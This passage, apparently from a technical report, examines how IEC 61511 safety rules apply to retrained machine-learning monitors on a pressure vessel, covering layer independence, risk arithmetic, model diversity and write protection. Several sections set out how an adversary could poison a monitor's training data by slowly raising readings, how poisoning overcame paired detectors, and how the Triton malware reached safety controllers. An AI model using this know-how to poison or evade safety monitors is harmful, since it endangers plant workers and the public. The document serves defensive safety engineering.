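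Both sides of this debate consider equipment, networks and people, but a retrained model could undo the separation in any of the four architectures. For example, an engineer might update the learned trip limit of an air-gapped SIS each month from a memory stick, using parameters retrained on BPCS data. A false reading in the BPCS can then change the trip limit within a month, even though no cable connects the two systems.

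### From the transmitter to the parameters

On the vessel, the path begins at the pressure transmitter, which sends its signal to the BPCS. The controller passes each value to a historian, the database where a plant stores past readings. Every Friday a script takes the last four weeks of readings from the historian, discards those it classes as invalid and uses the rest as the training set. The training algorithm then calculates their average and sets it as the monitor's new centre.

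Several people can influence the result, including the technician who calibrates the transmitter, the operator who changes the set point, an engineer who forces a value in the controller, the historian's administrator and whoever maintains the script. Most plants would probably say that only the person maintaining the script has programming access to the monitor.

With n readings in the training set, the new centre is

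c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n.

A reading that is 1 bar too high raises the centre by 1/n bar. At one reading a minute, n is 40,320, so no single reading has much effect. But someone who raises every reading by 3 bar moves the upper alarm limit from 22 to 25 bar, just as an engineer would by typing in the new limit.

It is debatable whether this amounts to programming access under note 2. The phrase most naturally means permission to change code or settings, which a transmitter does not have. Every input affects what a program does, so if that were enough, every sensor in the plant would have programming access and the note would be useless.

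One answer is to separate readings that a program only checks from readings that also change how it checks later ones. A fixed trip compares a reading of 25 bar with its limit and does not change the limit. Retraining changes the limit, and the change lasts after the readings have returned to normal. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because an ordinary controller also depends on past readings, for example through a filter that averages the last ten seconds. However, engineers specify the filter, test it over its full range and know how quickly an old reading loses its effect, whereas nobody specifies what the monitor's centre will be next month.

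On balance, it seems right to treat training data as a write path to the parameters, and access to that data as slow, indirect programming access. The note defines independence by what the access can cause, and an adversary can cause the same dangerous failure through the training data as through direct programming access. An assessor who follows the literal wording could still disagree.

This dispute hardly affects the outcome for a learned function inside an SIS. If the monitor closes the shutdown valve, the historian and the retraining script can both harm a safety function, so clause 11.2.2 makes them part of the SIS. Few historians could meet the required SIL. Clause 11.2.4 leads to a similar result, because a BPCS whose false readings can move a trip limit is not independent enough to preserve the SIS's integrity. The plant could avoid both problems by checking and approving each new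 set of parameters before installation. The rules on write protection and modification would then apply.

Clause 11.2.2 does not cover a monitor that has a risk reduction credit but sits outside the SIS, though the second edition's clause 9.3.5 can apply if the plant treats the monitor as a BPCS protection layer. Each such layer must be independent of the initiating source, and of any other credited BPCS layer, to the extent that its claimed risk reduction requires. In the Kenexis transcript, the note to this clause lists items that an assessor can consider, including field devices, "program databases" and engineering tools. A historian that supplies training data also belongs on that list. Marszal's rule of thumb is stricter than the clause and allows the layers to share only the processor. By that rule, a monitor that reads the control loop's transmitter would get no credit against a failure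 of that loop, even if it were never retrained.

### The exception for operating information

The strongest objection is that the standard expressly permits the exchange of operating information. A pressure reading is clearly operating information, and a plant could argue that it sends the monitor only information of this kind.

But the permission holds only if the exchange does not compromise the safety functions. In the second edition, clause 11.7.4.1 requires that no failure of a communication interface adversely affect the ability of the SIS to reach or maintain a safe state. In Kenexis's episode on interfaces, Marszal extends this to failures in the equipment at the other end. He describes a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the BPCS's memory that holds a command to bypass a safety function. The interface copies the bit correctly, and the safety function is disabled even though the link has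 not failed. A false pressure reading could likewise pass unaltered through the historian into a training set.

Modern systems use a three-step exchange for bypass commands. The BPCS sends the request, the SIS repeats it back and asks for confirmation, and the BPCS confirms. A single flipped bit cannot complete the sequence. The exchange would do little against poisoning, because it only verifies that the BPCS sent the value, which could still be false. An attacker who controls the BPCS could also confirm the request.

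The same episode contains a better precedent for the objection. In a batch process, the BPCS routinely sends the SIS the batch's current step, and the SIS activates or deactivates a function depending on that step. Ordinary operating information therefore already changes which protection applies. But engineers have specified the steps in advance and can test the SIS in each one, whereas a retrained centre can take any value the data produce. The precedent would support a monitor that chooses between a few approved centres, for example 20 bar for one product and 23 bar for another, but gives much less support to one that calculates its own centre.

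### Accident frequency with a shared cause

The effect on risk is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that the vessel faces 0.1 demands a year, that the monitor together with the operator's response has a PFD of 0.1, and that the SIS has a PFD of 0.005. The demand rate is the usual figure for a failing control loop. According to the Kenexis episode on clause 8, the second edition does not let analysts assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous BPCS failures per hour as an initiating source, which is about one in eleven years. If the layers are independent, the accident frequency is

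0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or once in 20,000 years. The relief valve is left out of this sum. It would lower the result by its own PFD.

Now add an attacker who succeeds 0.01 times a year and does two things. Over several weeks the attacker raises the set point in small steps while the monitor retrains on the readings. Once the monitor no longer objects to high pressure, the attacker drives the pressure towards the trip limit. The demand and the loss of the monitor now come from the same cause, so the monitor's PFD on this occasion is 1. If q is the probability that the SIS also fails during the attack, the total frequency is

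f = 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × q.

| Condition of the SIS during the attack | q | Added by the attack, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with its own sensor | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One chance in ten that the attack disables it | 0.1045 | about 1 × 10⁻³ | about 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Reads the same falsified sensor | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

With a sound SIS, the attacker doubles the accident frequency, which is serious, but the monitor is still worth having. Without it, the SIS would face 0.11 demands and there would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, so the monitor's actual risk reduction factor has fallen from 10 to 5.5. In the last row, accidents happen about once a century, 200 times as often as the original analysis predicted.

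The last row requires a different attack, in which the attacker makes a shared transmitter read 20 bar while the true pressure climbs. The monitor receives the same false reading, so it raises no alarm even without poisoning. Clause 11.2.10 warns against this fault, though here somebody has caused it deliberately. Retraining could also lead to this row if the trip limit itself were learned from readings the attacker had raised.

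The attack rate of 0.01 is an assumption, and the table's results are only as reliable as that figure. The ratio between the first and last rows is more informative because it is the same for any attack rate. The attack adds 200 times as much when the SIS shares the falsified sensor.

### The beta factor and the attacker

Engineers usually calculate shared failures with the beta-factor model. The factor β is the fraction of a device's failures that disable its twin at the same time. Take two shutdown valves in series, either of which can stop the feed. With the failure rate λ and the test interval T introduced earlier, the PFD of the pair is approximately

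PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The first term covers the valves failing separately, and the second covers them failing together. With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, the PFD would be about 0.00013 if β were zero. A β of 5 per cent raises it to 0.00062, of which the second term contributes 0.0005. Analysts estimate β either from experience with similar equipment or by using a checklist that scores factors such as separation, diversity and training. Values of a few per cent are common.

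Giving the monitor and the SIS a cautious β, perhaps 10 per cent, does not account for the attacker. The two layers are not identical, but even if every failure of the SIS also made the monitor fail, which is the strongest dependence the β model can represent, both would fail on only 0.005 of demands. The accident frequency would then be 0.1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The attack on the shared sensor adds 0.01 a year, twenty times as much.

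The model cannot produce that figure because β only splits the devices' existing failures into independent and shared ones. An attack adds new failures and creates a demand while the layers are down. Better hardware does not help either, because halving the failure rate λ halves the shared term in the formula but does not change the attacker's success rate.

The factor T/2 also depends on faults arising at random between tests, whereas an attacker can wait until the day after a test, when almost the whole interval T remains before the next one. Past failures are a reasonable guide to β for causes such as corrosion, which does not adapt when an engineer changes the material. They are a less reliable guide to attacks, because an attacker can respond to the plant's defences.

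### The security clauses

The first edition covered deliberate attack only lightly. Since 2016, clause 8.2.4 has required a security risk assessment that identifies the vulnerabilities of the SIS. According to Marszal on the Kenexis podcast, the assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and consequences of the resulting events. It must also consider the phases of the system's life from design to maintenance, determine whether the plant needs further risk reduction, and describe the measures taken against the threats. Clause 11.2.12 requires the SIS design to provide the necessary resilience against the identified risks.

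Clause 8.2.4 has two limits when applied to a learned monitor. First, according to Primatech, its examples of threats are human error and intentional attacks on hardware, application programs and related software. The examples don't include training data, although the wording could cover them. Second, the clause concerns the SIS. A plant may include the SIS in a security assessment of its whole automation system, but a credited monitor outside the SIS is assessed only if the plant chooses that wider scope.

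Marszal considers the wider scope essential. Hacking the SIS alone usually achieves very little, because the attacker also has to cause the event that the SIS exists to stop. Retraining makes it easier to do both, because the operator who can raise the set point can use that one permission both to keep the monitor from detecting the demand and to create it.

Marszal's own method, which he developed with Jim McGlone in the book *Security PHA Review*, starts from the plant's existing hazard study. For each accident scenario, the team asks whether an attacker could remotely cause the initiating event and also defeat every safeguard. If so, the team recommends either stronger security or a safeguard that nobody can hack, depending on the consequence. Marszal sets aside a scenario with a spring-loaded relief valve because a remote attacker can't make the spring fail.

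The method would set aside the vessel's poisoning scenario because of the relief valve, but that seems premature. If attacks that defeat both the monitor and the trip succeed 0.01 times a year and the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, ruptures occur 0.0001 times a year, ten times the target in Goteti's worked case. The method is good at finding scenarios that an attacker can carry out from start to finish, but a plant with one mechanical safeguard left should still check whether that safeguard is enough by itself.

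BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists common assumptions that have consequences for safety. One is that defending the network alone will make safety-critical functions resilient. Poisoning through the set point is a good reason to doubt this, because the readings are genuine and reach the historian by the route the firewall is meant to allow.

### Attack probabilities in a layer analysis

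Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, add attacks to the calculation itself. LOPA, or layer of protection analysis, is the usual name for the multiplication of frequencies and PFDs used above. Their starting point is that physical failures of the BPCS and the SIS may well be independent, but that the data link between the two systems makes successful attacks on them dependent. An attacker can reach the SIS directly, with probability P(A_S), or can first take over the BPCS, with probability P(A_B), and then cross the link, with probability P(A_BS). The probability that the SIS falls to an attack is then

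P(S) = P(A_S) + P(A_B)P(A_BS) − P(A_S)P(A_B)P(A_BS).

They apply the method to a simulated chemical reactor that could overflow, run by real control equipment at Qatar University. They estimate P(A_B) at 0.033 from an attack tree and penetration tests. With their chosen design values of 0.003 for P(A_S) and 0.0426 for P(A_BS), their formulas give a probability of about 0.0023 that both systems are compromised. Treating the two systems as independent and multiplying their separate probabilities would give 0.00015, roughly a sixteenth of that.

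Ordinary LOPA requires a risk reduction factor of 113 from the SIS on this reactor. With attacks included, the requirement is 117 even if the SIS is perfectly secure, because attackers can still make the BPCS fail. At the chosen design values, it rises to 500. If P(A_S) exceeds about 0.0067, attacks alone use up the whole tolerable accident frequency, so no SIS is reliable enough and the plant has to improve security.

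The method's main weakness is its reliance on attack probabilities. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed data on these exist, and they present their own values as an illustration. The result is also sensitive to the values chosen. A change of 0.001 in P(A_S) alters the required risk reduction by about 15 per cent when the probabilities are small and by about 80 per cent near the limit. The method is therefore more useful for comparing designs, such as those with and without a data link, than for certifying that a plant meets its target.

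The model would also need an extension before it could cover a retrained monitor. It assumes that every layer other than the BPCS and the SIS is independent of both. In the reactor example, manual intervention by operators has a PFD of 0.1, even when the initiating event is a cyber attack. A learned monitor that alerts those operators would belong in this layer. If the attacker has already blinded the monitor and the operators have no other warning, the PFD becomes 1. Without counting the SIS, the frequency of attacks that get past both the operators and the dike around the tank then rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year. An analyst could represent this by adding retraining as another route from the BPCS, with its own probability of success. That probability would depend on how far the adversary can shift the monitor using the readings they control.

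## Whether several learned monitors count as diverse

An operator who does not trust a single learned monitor can install a second one. An adversary would then have to mislead both, and the operator might want to claim more risk reduction for the pair. That claim depends on how often the two monitors fail together, which IEC 61511 addresses partly through diversity.

### Diversity in the standard

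The first edition defines diversity as the "existence of different means performing a required function". A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that different physical methods or design approaches may achieve diversity. The vessel's relief valve and its 28-bar trip are clearly diverse, since one relies on a spring and the other on a transmitter, a program and a shutdown valve. Two learned monitors could also meet the definition if one were a neural network and the other a simple average.

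Diversity is one of the four considerations in clause 9.5, but the first edition sets no minimum for it and no scale for measuring it. The clause's stricter test is whether shared failures are sufficiently unlikely. Two monitors with different designs can still fail on the same readings, so they could meet the definition of diversity without passing this test.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

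In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will fail independently. The versions run in parallel and the system uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

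The classic test of the method is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

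Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. With the same individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on all of those inputs. If these two programs had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together about 0.3 times in the whole experiment.

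Some of the students had made the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

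Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had not followed a rigorous development process. They also cited their own study, which had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the other study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same input. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion with twenty programs from four universities. That group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that hardware failures from physical wear are generally accepted as independent,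 but the same does not follow for software design faults.

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment used one small problem and student programmers, and that the result may not extend to other programs. The experiment also does not show that extra versions are useless. According to the reply, a single program failed on average 0.0007 of the time. A group of three, counted as failing when at least two of its programs failed, did so 0.00004 of the time. This is a seventeenfold improvement, but independent failures would have brought the rate down to about 0.000001. An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

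Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

### How two monitors can differ

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together because they contained programming errors. Two learned monitors can fail together without such errors if they learned from the same false readings.

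A second monitor on the vessel could use a different architecture, for example one that centres on the median of past readings instead of the average. A few extreme readings would move the average but hardly affect the median. But if an adversary raises every reading by 3 bar, both centres rise by 3 bar. A different architecture therefore helps only against attacks that exploit a weakness the two methods don't share.

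Training the monitors on different data helps more, provided the adversary cannot influence both data sets. If one monitor learned from even days and the other from odd days, a month-long attack would still poison both. A second pressure transmitter with its own data store would be better. But Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because they share the same location and protection, and usually the same supply chain. A sensor for another quantity, such as temperature, makes falsification harder, since the false signals must be consistent with each other. It does not help much if somebody raises the set point, because the real temperature may rise along with the real pressure.

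Giving the monitors different retraining schedules slows the adversary down. Suppose the readings rise steadily by r bar a week. Once the rise has lasted T weeks, a centre averaged over the last T weeks is about rT/2 below the current reading. The vessel's monitor averages over four weeks, so its centre lags by 2r, and it does not alarm if the readings rise by less than 1 bar a week. A second monitor that averages over 26 weeks lags by 13r and does not alarm if they rise by less than about 0.15 bar a week. (This ignores the wait between retrainings.) Avoiding both alarms therefore takes the adversary more than six times as long as avoiding the first alone, but neither monitor limits how far the centre can eventually move.

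### A test with two detectors

Kravchik and colleagues tested a pair of detectors against poisoning, as a small part of a study whose main results concern single detectors. Each detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals and raises an alarm when a signal differs too much from its reconstruction. One processed windows of 2 time steps and the other windows of 22, and either could raise the alarm. The signals were artificial sine waves with added noise. The researchers counted how many poisoning samples it took before the detectors accepted a false signal of a given size, where 1 is the full range of the normal signal:

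| Detector | Samples for an attack of size 0.4 | Samples for an attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short window alone | 5 | 8 |
| Long window alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

At both attack sizes, the pair required more samples than the total for the two detectors attacked separately, probably because each sample had to avoid an alarm from both. The gain is striking for two models that differed only in window length. The larger attack needed more than six times as much data as the original training set, which was as long as ten poisoning samples. If the original set had covered four weeks of operation, the attack would have taken almost six months. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during a long attack an operator may notice something, or normal drift may make the poison ineffective.

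The attack therefore took more work against the pair, but it still succeeded at both sizes. The figure of 62 samples comes from one algorithm attacking one pair of models on synthetic data. A better algorithm might need fewer, so the figure is not a lower bound. In tests on single detectors, the researchers' algorithms could, given unlimited time, make a model accept any attack that its output range allowed. Some voting ensembles do have a proven bound, but it comes from how developers divide the training data among the models, and adding a second detector alone does not provide it.

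### Correlated errors between large models

Evidence on pairs of plant monitors is scarce, but researchers have compared the errors of many large language models. Nobody was attacking those models, so the results show how much independence separate development provides under ordinary conditions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two highly accurate monitors from competing suppliers may therefore be less diverse than they appear.

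Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Majority votes can even do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

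Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but an assessor who tests monitors two at a time could easily underestimate the chance that all of them fail together.

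Frequent disagreement is not good evidence of diversity either. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three models that flag unsafe text, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of them scored 0.60 with each other, while the third, Llama-Guard, scored only 0.30 and 0.34 with them. Llama-Guard's policy gives heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, so it may disagree because it has a different task. If so, it does not meet the standard's definition of diversity, which requires different means of performing the same function.

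The work closest to the two-monitor problem is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Two models check the same claims, and an error goes unnoticed if both accept a false one. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

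The formula also applies to two plant monitors when either can raise the alarm. Suppose each misses a dangerous condition one time in ten:

| Correlation of errors | Both miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.26 | 0.033 | 30 |
| 0.36 | 0.042 | 24 |

The values 0.26 and 0.36 are the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families and from the same family, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal states. Correlations between pressure monitors may be quite different, but the table shows that a moderate correlation removes most of the expected gain. Choosing language models from different families helped little. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another method of reading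 the internal states, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

Even two perfectly independent monitors would not reduce the vessel's risk by a factor of 100 if both sent their alarms to the same operator. An operator's response typically has a PFD of 0.1, which would limit the complete layer to a factor of 10. Like the beta factor, a correlation measured on ordinary errors does not describe how monitors fail under attack.

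### A frozen copy beside the retrained monitor

A plant could also keep a copy of the monitor with its parameters locked and run it beside the version it retrains. Under the standard's definition, the copy adds little diversity because it has the same architecture, code and original training data as the retrained version. Any flaw that was present when the plant made the copy is in both. But later readings cannot change the copy, so it is independent of any poisoning that begins after it was made. This is a good reason to assess independence and diversity separately, as clause 9.5 does.

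Suppose the frozen copy has its centre at 20 bar and poisoned readings have moved the retrained monitor's centre to 23 bar. At a true pressure of 24 bar, the frozen copy raises an alarm and the retrained monitor does not. At 21.5 bar, neither raises an alarm, so comparing alarms would not reveal the change. Comparing the two centres directly would reveal it at any pressure. Retraining can change a neural network's parameters even when nothing is wrong, so engineers would need to compare how both versions respond to a fixed set of test readings.

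A disagreement shows that retraining has changed the monitor's behaviour, but not whether drift or poisoning caused the change. Somebody has to look for an explanation outside the data, for example in the production schedule.

Agreement between the two versions is even weaker evidence. Neither version raises an alarm if an attacker falsifies the current pressure reading to show 20 bar, if the poisoning began before the plant made the copy, or if neither version ever learned to recognise the dangerous condition. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two models exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. A frozen copy and the retrained version probably share more ordinary errors than two separately developed models do.

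The value of a disagreement also depends on how the plant responds. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran a pair of programs and had a safe response when the outputs differed. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap system disconnected itself, and the crew could continue with backup procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red. A chemical plant can shut down, but this is expensive, and an adversary who could not cause an accident might still poison the data to cause repeated shutdowns.

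If the retrained monitor and its frozen copy must agree before an alarm sounds, an adversary can silence both by poisoning the retrained one. If either can raise the alarm, the frozen copy still provides protection, but it also brings back the false alarms that retraining was meant to remove. Kravchik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drift made a detector trained on old data useless. Operators are likely to silence an outdated copy or ask for a new one, and a new copy made from the retrained monitor would include any earlier poisoning.

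## Fixed logic, write protection and retraining as a modification

A frozen copy protects the vessel only as long as nobody can change it. IEC 61511 allows hard-wired safety logic, which nobody can reprogram, but does not require it, contrary to a common belief. For programmable systems, the standard relies on write protection and a modification procedure, and a plant that retrains a monitor has to reconcile the retraining with both.

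### Hard-wired logic as an option

The first edition defines a non-programmable system as one based on "non-computer technologies". Its examples are hard-wired electrical and electronic systems and mechanical, hydraulic and pneumatic ones. On the vessel, a pressure switch could open a relay at 28 bar and cut the power to the shutdown valve without any software. But according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an SIS may or may not include software, and one of the longest clauses in the standard covers software for safety functions.

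The first edition's redundancy rules give hard-wired logic no advantage. At SIL 2, a non-programmable logic solver must normally tolerate one hardware fault, so the plant needs two of them. A plant can use a single programmable logic solver if more than 90 per cent of the solver's random failures are safe or detected by its own diagnostics. A relay with a welded contact cannot signal the fault. The second edition dropped this percentage from its redundancy table, according to *Changes in IEC 61511 edition 2* (Bratt, 2015), a presentation by a member of the standard's committee.

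Clause 11.2.8 of the first edition comes closest to requiring fixed logic. It requires a manual means of operating the final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the logic solver, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. On the vessel, the button would cut power to the shutdown valve directly, so retraining could not affect it. But an operator would still have to press it, and would have little reason to if the monitor raised no alarm.

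### Where learned parameters belong

The first edition sorts programming languages by how much they let the user change:

| Class | What the user can do | Typical example | Standard that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program language | Adjust a few parameters | Range or alarm level of a smart pressure transmitter | IEC 61511 |
| Limited variability language | Combine ready-made functions | Ladder diagram in a programmable controller | IEC 61511 |
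| Full variability language | Program a wide variety of functions | C or Java on a general-purpose computer | IEC 61508-3 |

Retraining changes a monitor's software under the first edition of IEC 61511, because learned parameters are data and that edition's definition of software includes data. According to a note, the word "data" was added to a definition taken from another standard. The first edition also lists "limits" among the contents of application software, and the monitor's alarm limit is one. The second edition replaces the term "application software" with "application program", as O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* confirms, so a plant that relies on the older definition should check the current one.

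The parameters are harder to classify. The centre of the vessel's monitor looks like a fixed-program parameter, since the standard's examples include alarm levels. But a person chooses an alarm level in that class, whereas a training algorithm sets the centre, and developers usually write such algorithms in a full variability language. A neural network fits the class even less well, because it may have many thousands of weights that together determine what it does, and an engineer cannot check them one by one against a specification.

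IEC 61508-3 has an annex for systems that data can modify. On its engineering blog, the chip maker Analog Devices gives the example of a laser scanner whose range, resolution and zones an engineer sets to suit a particular robot cell. The manufacturer has already designed the underlying functions to the standard, and the data adapt them. This resembles retraining, except that the engineer can compare the scanner's zones with a drawing of the cell, and no such drawing exists for the monitor.

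The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), expands this annex. It separates fixed, limited and open functionality and, within each, configuration from programming. A neural network could plausibly count as open functionality that is configured rather than programmed. The annex is only informative, but the distinction is useful because it depends on what a change can do to the function, not on whether the change is in code or data. By that test, the vessel's single centre is a fixed-program parameter, and a network's weights are much closer to a full variability program.

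A monitor in the last class must meet IEC 61508, which has a new edition in preparation. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft that BSI published for comment uses TR 5469's classes. It applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope does not mention Class III, which includes some neural networks.

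### The rules on write access

Several clauses of the first edition keep programmable logic fixed once a plant is running, and most of them allow exceptions.

Clause 11.7.1.5 requires the operator interface to prevent changes to the SIS application software. If the BPCS has to send safety information to the SIS, the plant should use a system that permits writing only to specific variables. The plant may change programs and data only through the maintenance and engineering interface, which needs access security. Under clause 11.7.2.4, the plant can switch write access on or off only through that interface, with documentation and security measures. It may have to unplug programming panels during normal operation.

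Clause 11.6.4 requires write protection for smart sensors "to prevent inadvertent modification from a remote location". A plant may leave a sensor writable if a safety review allows it, and the reviewers should consider, among other things, that people do not always follow procedures.

Protected parameters appear again in clause 11.4.4, as a condition for reducing redundancy. A plant may install one fewer redundant sensor or valve than the standard normally requires if the function is below SIL 4 and the device has a suitable record of prior use, allows users to adjust only process-related parameters, and protects those adjustments with a jumper or password. At SIL 2, this can mean one pressure transmitter instead of two. A plant can leave the parameters unprotected without violating this clause, but it then needs the second transmitter.

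If the vessel's monitor is part of the SIS and the Friday script can write a new centre whenever it runs, the plant has in effect left the engineering interface open. The plant could comply by having an engineer enable write access, install an approved version and disable access again. That would stop an intruder from installing a model, but an engineer could still install a poisoned one. Notes to clause 12.7.2.3 address this problem more directly. They advise engineers to verify that modifiable parameters are protected against erroneous values as well as unauthorised changes, and that application data keep the system "within a known safe boundary". A centre of 23 bar is an erroneous value for a vessel that should run at 20 bar, even if an authorised person installs it.

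Ordinary industrial controllers already make such changes easy. *Updating the AI model*, a section of Beckhoff's manual for its control software, explains how to replace a model without recompiling or stopping the controller's program. The program closes the current session and loads the new file. It does not have to change if the new model has the same inputs and outputs, and the manual recommends retesting the project only when those inputs or outputs change.

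This makes sense for keeping a machine running, but it is the wrong distinction for safety, because a monitor with its centre at 23 bar takes the same input and gives the same kind of output as one with its centre at 20. Beckhoff does not claim that the procedure suits safety functions. According to the manual, the model also cannot respond to requests during the exchange. In an SIS, a plant would have to treat that gap much like a bypass, for which the second edition requires compensating measures and a log entry, according to Bratt.

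### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers loaded malware, now known as Triton, into safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, accepted new logic only when a physical key switch on the front was in the program position. Staff had left the controllers that the attackers reached open to writes by leaving the key in that position. The attackers loaded the malware from an SIS engineering workstation to which they had already gained remote access.

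Investigators from the security company FireEye reported that the plant shut down when application code in the redundant processors failed a validation check. The shutdown led to the discovery of the malware, and nobody was hurt. US government analysts found that, once installed, the malware could change the controller's memory regardless of the key's position. Turning the key back afterwards would therefore not have removed the attackers' access.

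The attack shows why the clauses on write access matter, but retraining weakens them. Triton's developers had to learn a proprietary protocol and find a flaw in the controller's firmware. Someone who poisons a monitor needs only to influence the readings, because the plant's own staff turn the key every Friday and load the retrained model. The check that exposed Triton, which compares redundant processors' copies of a program, would not detect the poisoning because all the processors would receive the same model.

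### What clause 17 requires for each new model

Clause 17 of the first edition governs every modification of an SIS. The plant must have a procedure for authorising and controlling changes. Before each change, it must identify the hazards that the change may affect and analyse the impact on functional safety. If the analysis shows an impact, the plant must return to the earliest safety lifecycle phase that the change affects. Work may not begin without authorisation, and only qualified and trained people may do it.

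Retraining a monitor that closes the shutdown valve changes a trip point in the safety requirements specification, which belongs to an early phase of the safety lifecycle. Each Friday, the plant would have to revise the specification and then repeat the later phases as far as the change affects them. Operators must also understand the trip points, so somebody would have to tell them the new one.

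The plant must record each change, including its reason, impact analysis, approvals, configuration history and tests. The tests must verify that the change works as intended and that it has not harmed anything else. The reason may be the most useful part of the record against poisoning. A reviewer can check "the plant changed to product B on 3 March" against the production schedule, whereas "the readings have risen" only describes the data.

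Clause 5.2.6.1.5 of the first edition requires a functional safety assessment of any tool that the plant uses for a safety lifecycle activity, and a retraining script that calculates a trip point is clearly such a tool. The assessment team must include at least one senior competent person from outside the design team. Bratt reports that the second edition requires an assessment of a modification to take the impact analysis into account. The second edition has what O'Reilly calls a grandfather clause for existing systems, but Control Global points out that changes to those systems must still meet IEC 61511.

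Clause 17 is much weaker outside the SIS. A note recommends reviewing changes to the BPCS, other equipment and operating conditions in case they alter the nature or frequency of demands on the SIS, but it does not call for the full procedure. Retraining a credited monitor could change those demands, since the monitor is there to stop some excursions before they reach the trip.

### Proof testing after a change

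Clause 16.3.1.6 of the first edition also requires full proof testing after any change to the application logic. A full proof test covers the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements. Technicians would have to close the shutdown valve, which normally stops production, so no plant would do this every week.

It is debatable whether a new centre changes the logic, because the comparison stays the same and only the number in it changes. The argument that the logic is unchanged is weak for a neural network, because its logic is in its weights. In either case, the clause allows an exception if the plant carries out "appropriate review and partial testing" to ensure that it has implemented the changes correctly. For a retrained monitor, engineers could replay a fixed set of signals through the new version without testing the valve, which retraining has not affected.

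However, the exception requires only a check that the plant implemented the change correctly, and a poisoned centre can pass that check. The review also has to determine whether the new value is right, and the clause does not specify how to do this.

### The comparison with recalibration

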